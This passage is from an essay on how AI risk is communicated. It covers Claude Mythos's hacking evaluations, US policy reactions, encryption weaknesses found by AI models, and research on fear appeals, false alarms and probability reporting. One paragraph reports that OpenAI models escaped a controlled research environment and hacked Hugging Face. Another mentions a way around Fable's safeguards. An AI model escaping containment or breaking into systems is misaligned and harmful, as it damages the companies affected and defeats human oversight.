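Nobody was defending these networks, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute said it could not tell whether Mythos could break into well-defended systems. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported this as a finding that Mythos couldn't reliably do so, which understates the risk because the institute hadn't tested it. Quoting "3 of 10" as the chance of a break-in at a bank would exaggerate the risk.

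The institute had underestimated the pace of change. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold in a year. By February it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that estimate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, though the institute could not say whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

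Critics doubted that Mythos was a leap. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, described its score of 83.1 per cent on a standard security test, compared with 66.6 per cent for Opus 4.6, as solid incremental progress. The same scores mean that Mythos failed about half as often. In Anthropic's trial using known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, and Mythos produced 181. The institute's result lies between these two impressions, with Mythos completing 22 of the 32 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completing 16.

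Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Guardian that Anthropic had not "substantiated" its claims, according to a summary in Claw Times. In the same article, Gary Marcus said Amodei seemed to have graduated from the "same school of hype and exaggeration" as Sam Altman. Khlaaf's criticism was reasonable while most of the flaws remained secret. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, or about 200 each on average. That total is still hard to interpret, because Anthropic did not say how much code the partners had searched or how many of the flaws older tools would have caught.

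The repairs, the maintainers' accounts and the British tests make it very likely that AI had become much better at finding flaws. They give less support to the idea that Mythos was unique. Anthropic expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Later the same month, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* cited two evaluations showing that Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If those American models include Mythos, rivals caught up sooner than Anthropic expected.

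Anthropic also stood to gain. It was preparing to sell shares, had set a price for later use of Mythos, and by June was selling a product that scans code for flaws. *Against Credulous AI Hype* raises the possibility that Anthropic was building excitement for a model that wasn't ready. The paper was responding to the commentator Wiblin, who thought that releasing Mythos would probably have pushed Anthropic's annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and that holding it back was therefore a real sacrifice. Nobody has shown where that figure came from. Anthropic could have both lost sales and gained prestige, and neither would make the flaws less real.

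Anthropic's accusers had interests too. Altman, who runs its main competitor, OpenAI, called Anthropic's messaging "fear-based marketing" (Axios, *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*, 2026). In 2023 he had himself said "We face existential risk" (Olson, *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, 2026). Four months after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI said its own unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks.

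### The White House changes its mind

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column whose author discloses an engagement to an Anthropic employee, describes how Mythos changed the administration's attitude. Officials began discussing a formal government review of new models before release. The National Security Agency used Mythos to search for flaws in Microsoft products. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos.

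*Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting about the model in April 2026. This is better evidence of danger than Anthropic's own announcement, because the administration was in a bitter dispute with the company over military uses of its models and had no obvious reason to promote the company's product.

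The policy that followed was erratic. On 21 May President Trump called off an order on advanced AI hours before he was due to sign it, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. A few weeks later he issued a weaker order that explicitly barred mandatory licensing. In mid-June the government put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 for wider use, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reports. Later that month OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

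The government imposed the export controls because of a newly discovered way around Fable's safeguards. Kahn (2026), in *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government*, describes a reversal of roles, with the government alarmed and Anthropic reassuring. Anthropic said the method unlocked only some of Mythos's hacking abilities. More than 100 independent security experts signed an open letter arguing that other models already offered the same abilities and that defenders needed them. Anthropic stood to gain from this reassurance, as it had from its earlier warning, but Kahn thinks the reassurance was probably right.

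One official told Politico that "you can't tell everyone that your product might destroy the world" and then expect the government to stay out. That explains why officials intervened, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous Fable was. If Anthropic's warnings were only advertising, they backfired, because the company had to disable Mythos for all its users for two weeks. The government lifted its restrictions on Fable on 30 June, after the company strengthened the safeguards.

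People objected to the new policy for different reasons. Sacks said that restricting access to American models abandoned the strategy for beating China. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said it was "how you crash the U.S. AI market". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, saw the episode as a reason not to rely on too few models. Other critics feared that officials would block models whose answers they considered "woke", or demand favours in return for approval.

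Most of these objections concern the government's unpredictable use of its power, and clear published rules would address many of them. The objection about China would remain. If Chinese models can already do the same things, attackers can use those, and delaying an American model's release mainly deprives defenders of it.

### Which attacks involved AI

Anthropic's larger prediction was that attacks would become more frequent and destructive. To test it, researchers would need to count attacks over several years and establish what AI contributed to each. A few prominent incidents aren't enough to test the prediction, but they show how much AI's role can vary.

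AI's role was clearest in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No criminal was directing them. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in August. The incident confirmed that AI could break into a real company's systems, but Anthropic's April warning had mostly been about people misusing AI.

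The largest theft of the year is much weaker evidence. In late October, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*), which denied responsibility. Some headlines featured AI prominently, such as the Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026). A reader who saw only that headline might imagine hackers using something like Mythos.

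AI played a smaller role in Binance's own account. Greig (2026) writes in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* that the attack began in June, when an engineer trying to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software. The hackers also used fake recruitment interviews, took over employees' devices and compromised an AI tool that belonged to Binance. The coding tool was only bait, and other popular software might have worked as well. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post in November that the hijacked internal tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

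*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) leaves AI out of its headline and mentions the internal tool in the summary. That gives readers a better idea of what happened, although the headline may make the interview sound like the sole cause. Binance has a reason to stress how elaborate the campaign was, because customers may forgive a sophisticated attack more readily than a careless mistake. Even so, nothing in Binance's account suggests that the hackers used an advanced model to find unknown flaws. Anyone who cites the theft as proof that Anthropic was right about Mythos exaggerates AI's part in it.

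Anthropic may still have been right, even though no surge in AI-driven attacks has been proven. This may be another case of the prevention paradox, since its partners spent those months repairing flaws.

### Flaws in the internet's encryption

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers by an unreleased Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to withstand quantum computers. One paper described a new attack, and three supported the security of some lattice systems. Three days later NIST, the agency that sets American encryption standards, said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it had assessed the results and still had confidence in its standards.

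By then the US government had announced a separate discovery. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, said American companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, in its own statement, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They are compatible if the harm would be severe but is not expected soon. Britain's cyber agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and also saw no immediate threat, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*.

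On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at each company had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, did not affect NIST's newer standards for resisting quantum computers, and were unrelated to the lattice papers. But they named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They also said they would move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule.

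Replacing encryption takes a long time. If a bank needs three years to switch and a practical attack is four years away, the bank is safe today but must start within a year. Both companies were hurrying to escape the danger, so some readers may have found it hard to believe that it wasn't immediate. The companies would have been easier to believe if they had explained how long the switch takes and why that meant starting early.

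Headlines differed in how clearly they conveyed the limits of the findings. Johnson (2026) put the most important limit in the headline, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. Constantin's (2026) headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, could reassure readers that AI had not created the flaws, or worry them that somebody else might already have found them. MacDonald's (2026) headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic confirm their models found weaknesses in the internet's encryption*, gave no limit, and the summary beneath it said that security agencies had "sounded the alarm". All three headlines were accurate, but someone who read only MacDonald's would probably have been the most frightened.

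Bitcoin's price fell sharply in early December, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*. On the day of the joint statement it rose by about 3 per cent, from roughly $43,300 to $44,700, and lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Prices move for many reasons, but this suggests that the reassurance had little lasting effect on traders. The companies also didn't say whether the weaknesses affected the elliptic-curve mathematics that Bitcoin uses to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, which was what traders most needed to know.

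The Financial Times reported that the discoveries did not break RSA-2048, a standard that protects much of online finance. That was good news for banks but could have made Bitcoin look less safe. A trader who thought the flaw was equally likely to be in RSA, in elliptic curves (which Bitcoin uses) or somewhere else would have put the risk to Bitcoin at one in three. Ruling out RSA would have raised it to one in two.

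The statement advertised what the companies' unreleased models could do, so they stood to gain from it. The British agency had no product to promote, so its confirmation is the best public evidence that the weaknesses are real. Outsiders still can't check how serious the weaknesses are or how soon anyone could exploit them. The companies could reassure more people by naming the algorithms that are safe, but each name would also narrow the search for anyone trying to find the weaknesses.

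## How audiences respond to alarm and reassurance

People who argue about AI warnings often assume that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, that frightening news spreads panic, that fear makes people act, or that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. Researchers have tested all four claims, but much of the evidence on fear and false alarms comes from studies of health campaigns and tornado warnings, not AI.

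### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

The distraction hypothesis is that talk of existential risk lowers concern about present harms. It became popular in 2023, when a Nature editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". An essay in Scientific American accused AI companies of publishing research reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Most of the experimental evidence, however, concerns the public rather than regulators.

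*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, run between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five news headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

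Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
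| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't seem to distract them from present harms. Five of the six ratings of present harms in the table rose, though most of the increases could be due to chance.

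The exception was the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and about three of those tests would look significant by luck alone. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed significance. They measured impact again in Study 3, with a larger sample, and found a slight rise, with a margin of error that makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. Study 3 wasn't an exact repeat, because each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random, so a small distraction effect remains possible. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale.

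Participants in the study thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. The University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, oversimplifies this a little when it says that people are "much more worried" about present risks.

A more important limit is that participants in these experiments didn't have to choose between risks. They could rate both bias and extinction as serious, whereas a legislator with time for one hearing must pick a subject. We therefore can't tell from the experiments whether talk of extinction takes money or legislative time away from present harms.

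The evidence on institutions is thinner and more mixed. In one week in the autumn of 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic dangers, and ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work largely on present harms. But that same week, Britain's AI safety summit spent most of its risk discussions on extreme dangers. Nobody knows what these institutions would have done without the public argument about extinction.

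Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who doubted the election warnings, has said publicly he was wrong about the distraction argument. He thinks campaigners on present harms and those on catastrophic risks have often helped each other, though they are generally unwilling to work together. Swoboda and colleagues add that companies have recently expressed strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that talk of extinction lets them ignore those harms.

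### Did the news cause a panic about ChatGPT?

Sociologists use the term "moral panic" for a short period in which concern about something rises quickly, people turn hostile towards its supposed cause, most agree there is a threat, and the fear is out of proportion to the danger. New technologies have often set off such fears. For example, people once worried that radio would replace social life. Theorists usually say the news media play a large part in creating these panics, but few researchers have tested this by comparing what people read with what they came to believe.

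Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic*, measured Dutch adults' exposure to news about ChatGPT during its first year. They collected 2,056 articles mentioning ChatGPT from Dutch newspapers and news sites between January and October 2023, and used software to score each sentence about it as negative, neutral or positive. Over the same months they surveyed a panel of Dutch adults four times, starting with 1,212 people and ending with 750. They estimated each person's exposure by combining the amount and tone of each outlet's coverage with how often that person used the outlet. Reading a newspaper five days a week counted as five times as much exposure to its coverage as reading it once a week.

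Awareness of ChatGPT rose from 56 to 88 per cent, and the news seems to have contributed. The researchers' model predicted that, among people who had not yet heard of ChatGPT, 54 per cent of those with high news exposure would learn about it by the next survey, compared with 45 per cent of those with low exposure.

Opinions about ChatGPT barely changed. On a scale from 1 (it will make society worse) to 7 (better), the average was 3.58 in January and February, 3.32 in March and April, and 3.59 by September and October. The dip came around the time OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but it was nearly gone by the summer. It may also reflect who answered, since the survey asked this question only of people who had heard of ChatGPT. Negative sentences became less common in the news over the year, and people whose usual outlets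 were more negative did not become more negative.

The study is good evidence that ChatGPT's arrival did not cause a panic in the Netherlands. It can't show that alarming news is harmless, because the coverage was not especially alarming. The study also estimated exposure from people's usual reading habits rather than the articles they read, so it could have missed a weak effect on opinion.

Dubèl and colleagues also suggest that the panic might not have happened yet. Earlier panics mostly concerned children and teenagers, and in 2023 children were probably not using ChatGPT much. Their paper came out in June 2025, two months before Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his death. Searches for AI regulation jumped that August, which fits their suggestion but doesn't amount to a panic. People were reacting to a teenager's reported death, and search counts can't show that their concern was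 excessive.

An hour of argument about AI risk may change more minds than months of ordinary news. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk at Harvard, then answered counterarguments and questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that among 89 people who gave estimates both before and after, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

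Reporting a 20-point jump would exaggerate the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 per cent, so the median could only move by a whole range. The mean rose by about 6 points, and 61 per cent of people gave the same answer both times. Nine of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. The event had no control group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and before Soares spoke, their median was already ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023.

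### Does fear make people act?

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change what people do by describing the harm that will follow if they don't. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) covering 248 samples and more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, which is a modest effect. A randomly chosen person who had received the frightening message would score higher than a randomly chosen person who had not about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the message had no effect.

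Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. The appeals worked better when they included ways for people to protect themselves, and when the goal was a single action, such as getting a vaccination, instead of a lasting change of habit.

*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-long dispute over whether frightening messages work. Opponents argue that such messages make people defensive and work only in very rare cases. Among public health bodies, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

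Researchers measure what people say more often than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes towards vaccination and intentions to get vaccinated. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got the vaccine. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a review of research on road safety messages, cites psychologists who argue that fear mainly affects how people think, and that we can't tell what someone will do just from knowing they are afraid.

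The extended parallel process model, a widely used theory, explains why advice matters so much. As *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* summarises it, people respond to a threat by trying to control either the danger or their fear. People who believe they can do something effective tend to do it, while those who feel helpless are more likely to resist the message, for example by deciding that the speaker is exaggerating.

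If this applies to AI, warnings about near-term risks have an advantage. A bank that warns customers about cloned voices can tell them to hang up and call back on a number they know. Warnings of extinction rarely include such practical advice, and Forlini criticized Jacob Coxon's posts for this. An ordinary reader can write to a politician, but it is hard to feel that one letter makes anyone safer. No one seems to have tested whether adding practical advice to warnings of extinction makes people more likely to act on them.

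### Which AI warnings people find compelling

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 warnings about AI on 1,063 Americans. They wrote three for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the warnings at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. People saw each warning about three times on average, and because they had to choose, they could not rate every warning highly.

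Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, they ranked fourth.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this happens because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives. They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion and policy even though a full nuclear war had never happened. They respond that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This is plausible, but it also suggests that extinction warnings could be more effective if people came to see AI disasters as part of their own experience.

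Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find messages that would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, but participants only chose which messages they found compelling, so the test is limited evidence of what would make people act. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and they often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Messages about jobs, the most compelling theme, might therefore lead more people to retrain than to sign a petition.

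The method also ranks messages only against each other, so a message's rank doesn't show how many people it persuades. With three messages per theme, one badly written sentence can pull down a whole theme. This happened with mental health, where a message about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real lowered the theme's average from about zero to below zero.

People can be concerned about existential risk even though it came last in the test. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60 per cent said they were concerned about losing control of AI, about the same as the 57 per cent who were concerned about jobs in a survey of five countries. They ran their test almost a year before Coxon resigned, and the enormous audience for his posts shows that an extinction warning can at least get attention.

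The bigger problem is that campaigners might use the ranking to decide which risks to warn about. Trippenbach and colleagues openly want to mobilise the public, and they consider catastrophic risks real. They propose to win support by talking about everyday worries, hoping that public pressure will also lead to rules against larger dangers. But people would have found the messages about jobs just as compelling if nobody had ever lost a job to AI. A campaigner who chooses warnings by how well they test will exaggerate the persuasive risks and neglect the others.

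The strategy could also produce the wrong laws. Voters worried about their jobs may demand wage insurance or retraining, neither of which would help keep an AI system under human control.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Jones's essay accuses technology executives of crying wolf. Some people who take extinction seriously worry that their own side may also seem to be crying wolf. If AI capable of killing everyone is 20 years away, people in the mid-2040s who remember the warnings of 2023 and 2026 may look at two decades of useful products, conclude that the experts were hysterical, and stop listening just as the danger becomes real.

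A common reply is that AI will keep changing people's lives in the meantime, so few of them will conclude that the concern was baseless. Some supposed false alarms also can't be judged yet. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI might surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, a forecast that nobody can call wrong before 2043. Others were never forecasts. Someone who proposes licensing powerful models isn't predicting that every unlicensed model will cause a disaster. Coxon's warning is more likely to be treated as a false alarm. He wrote only that AI "could" kill us all by the end of the decade, but many people will think he was wrong if we are still alive in 2031.

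Research on whether false alarms weaken people's response has focused most closely on tornadoes. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared places with higher and lower rates of false alarms between 1986 and 2004. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado could be expected to kill 12 to 29 per cent more people and injure 14 to 32 per cent more, other things being equal.

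That is a serious harm, but the evidence for it is indirect. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Researchers who asked people how they had responded to warnings got conflicting results.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning. A county's actual false alarm rate predicted whether people took protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were. This is puzzling, because the story of the boy who cried wolf depends on the villagers noticing his false alarms. People also disagreed about what a false alarm was. Some counted any weather that differed from the forecast, and others thought the term meant a siren going off by accident.

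*Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports a survey of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, which found no link between a county's actual false alarm rate and protective action. Residents believed weather warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who follow the weather closely notice more mistakes and also take more care. But false alarms were frequent almost everywhere in the sample, and about 30 per cent of participants lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, so the survey included few people with reliable warnings for comparison.

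Repeated false alarms can make people stop responding in some places. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the American town of Carnation, where the evacuation alarm had gone off without cause so often that the mayor, who drove to the evacuation site each time, found that nobody else was coming. With such sirens, everyone in one small town gets the same message and soon learns that it was wrong.

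*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) gives better evidence about cause and effect because it reports an experiment. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. They saw a temperature forecast and advice, and paid a large penalty if they left the roads unsalted and the temperature fell below freezing. Different groups received advice with different rates of false alarms.

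People made worse decisions when false alarms were very common, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, but also when they were very rare. Very rare false alarms probably led to worse decisions because an adviser can avoid nearly all false alarms only by failing to warn people on some icy nights. A slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved people's decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

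These studies suggest that false alarms probably do some harm, but that people are more forgiving than the villagers in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf." It is harder to say what this means for AI. Tornado warnings come from one agency, concern one kind of event and prove right or wrong within hours, whereas warnings about AI come from rival companies, critics and officials, and concern everything from fake videos to extinction. After a mistaken forecast about AI and elections, people might still trust a warning about AI and hacking, or they might distrust everyone who warns about AI. We can't tell from the tornado studies which is more likely.

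People can protect themselves from a tornado by going to the basement, so those who stop listening to tornado warnings put themselves in danger. Someone who stops listening to warnings about AI may lose nothing personally, at least at first, because most of the precautions are for companies and governments to take. Trust in AI warnings might therefore fade faster than trust in tornado warnings.

LeClerc and Joslyn's finding about probabilities is the easiest to apply. Someone who gives a 10 per cent chance of a harm has told listeners that it will probably not happen, and so has less to explain if it doesn't. But the study's participants made repeated decisions and could see that the probabilities were useful, which nobody can do with warnings of extinction.

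### What happens when reassurance proves wrong

To reduce false alarms, American forecasters now require stronger evidence before they issue a tornado warning. As a result, they miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons told the newspaper that there was merit in reducing false alarms. But he and Sutter had estimated that false alarms and shorter notice affect casualties by about the same amount, which suggests that trading one for the other would not save lives overall.

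An agency can't protect its reputation just by staying quiet, because failing to warn of a real danger also damages trust. Lim and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ripberger and others, which found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered people's trust in the National Weather Service and made them less inclined to respond to future warnings.

Britain's experience with BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, shows what can happen when officials reassure people. In 1989 a government working party judged the risk to humans "remote", but added that the consequences would be extremely serious if this judgment was wrong. Ministers repeated the reassuring part and told the public that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people,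 in whom it is fatal.

The official inquiry, which reported in 2000, concluded that the government had not lied. Ministers had believed the risk was remote and wanted to prevent an alarmist overreaction. But the inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake and found that the public felt betrayed in 1996. It based these findings on documents and testimony and did not measure how much trust fell. The case shows how officials can understate a risk without inventing anything, by saying that harm is unlikely and leaving out how severe it could be and how uncertain the estimate is.

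There seems to be no comparable study of reassurance about AI. The companies that offer it have little public trust to lose. In the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, 42 per cent of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 per cent thought they did.

Anthropic and OpenAI's December 2026 statement about encryption carries the same risk. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and they may well be right. But if thieves exploit one of these weaknesses before most banks have switched to newer standards, customers will probably forget that the reassurance covered only immediate threats.

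## How to report risks and benefits accurately

When Anthropic and OpenAI said that flaws in encryption posed no immediate threat, they gave no probability and didn't explain what "immediate" meant. British ministers had been similarly vague when they called the risk from BSE remote. Researchers in medicine, psychology and climate science have tested ways to state probabilities and define such terms, and a reporter can use most of them in a sentence or two.

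### Absolute numbers and natural frequencies

In October 1995, Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that a newer type of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer et al., 2007) cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. The warning gave the relative increase, but women deciding whether to stop also needed the absolute increase, which was about 1 in 7,000.

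Benefits and risks should be reported on the same scale. Suppose an AI tool for reading scans cuts missed cancers from 2 to 1 per 1,000 people screened and raises false alarms from 50 to 55. A company could truthfully announce "50 per cent fewer missed cancers, with only five more false alarms per 1,000", but this gives the benefit as a relative change and the harm as an absolute one. It would be fairer to say that for every 1,000 people screened, the tool finds one more cancer and wrongly alarms five more people.

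Natural frequencies are counts of people taken from a single starting group. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked 160 gynaecologists how likely a woman was to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram. The researchers told the doctors that 1 per cent of women have the disease, that the test detects 90 per cent of cases, and that it wrongly flags 9 per cent of healthy women. Only 21 per cent of the doctors chose the right answer, and many thought the chance was about 90 per cent.

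The problem is easier to solve when it is expressed as counts out of 1,000 women. Ten have cancer, and nine of them test positive. Of the other 990, about 89 also test positive. So 9 of the 98 women with a positive result have cancer, or about 1 in 10. After a lesson in how to convert probabilities into counts like these, 87 per cent of the doctors got the answer right.

Natural frequencies help less when people haven't been taught to use them. When McDowell and Jacobs combined the results of 35 articles in 2017, they found that natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers from about 4 to 24 per cent. Most people still got such problems wrong, so a reporter should also do the calculation and print the answer.

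### Ranges and probability words

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces readers' trust, as many journalists fear. Across five experiments with 5,780 people, participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. One experiment used versions of a BBC News article about the British labour market that gave the figures alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement that they were uncertain.

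*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) reports similar results from 10,519 people, using statistics about Covid-19. Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on trust in its source. A vague statement that the number was uncertain could lower both. A reporter covering Zeke Hausfather's estimate of the electricity used by a coding agent should therefore write "between 60 and 290 watt-hours" rather than "about 150, though this is uncertain".

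These experiments mostly concerned quantities that statisticians know how to estimate, whereas a range for the chance of human extinction reports only what experts believe. An earlier review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019), separates uncertainty about a number from doubts about the quality of the evidence behind it. A range conveys only the uncertainty about the number, so the reporter needs another sentence to say where the range came from.

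Probability words are convenient but unreliable. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90 per cent, "likely" as at least 66 per cent, "very unlikely" as at most 10 per cent and "exceptionally unlikely" as at most 1 per cent. David Budescu and colleagues tested the scale in 24 countries and reported in 2014 that people read the words as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. A danger described as "very likely" therefore sounds less probable than the scientists think it is, and one described as "very unlikely" sounds more probable. People interpreted the words more accurately when the numbers appeared beside them in the sentence.

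The scale would also be too coarse for the risk of extinction from AI, because "exceptionally unlikely" covers both one chance in a hundred and one in a million. The first would be an emergency, while most people would ignore the second, so anyone who has a number in mind should state it.

### Informing instead of persuading

Even accurate numbers can mislead if a writer picks only those that suit a cause. In 2020, Michael Blastland, the statistician David Spiegelhalter and three colleagues published five rules for communicating evidence, in the journal Nature. As listed by the mathematics magazine Plus, the rules are: inform rather than persuade, offer balance but not false balance, disclose uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence, and inoculate people against misinformation, which means warning them about misleading claims before they encounter them. Blastland and colleagues also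 asked whether experts had been open during the pandemic about unknowns, conflicts of interest, inconvenient data and their own values, according to extracts in a blog post by the climate scientist Curry (2020).

Informing people means giving them the facts they need to make a decision, including facts that might lead them to a decision the writer dislikes. An informative leaflet on AI and jobs would include both the fall in hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI and the fact that total unemployment has barely moved. The campaigners who ranked AI warnings by how compelling people found them were preparing to persuade, which means choosing facts for their effect on the audience.

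Persuasion is appropriate when the right action is clear, and fear appeals can then move people to act. Officials ordering people out of the path of a flood, for example, shouldn't open with a balanced discussion. With AI there is seldom an agreed precaution to persuade people to take, so the case for informing them is stronger. Balanced information may also work better with sceptics. According to Plus, research has found that people trust it more, which matters when many of them already hold strong views.

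### Checking a story about AI

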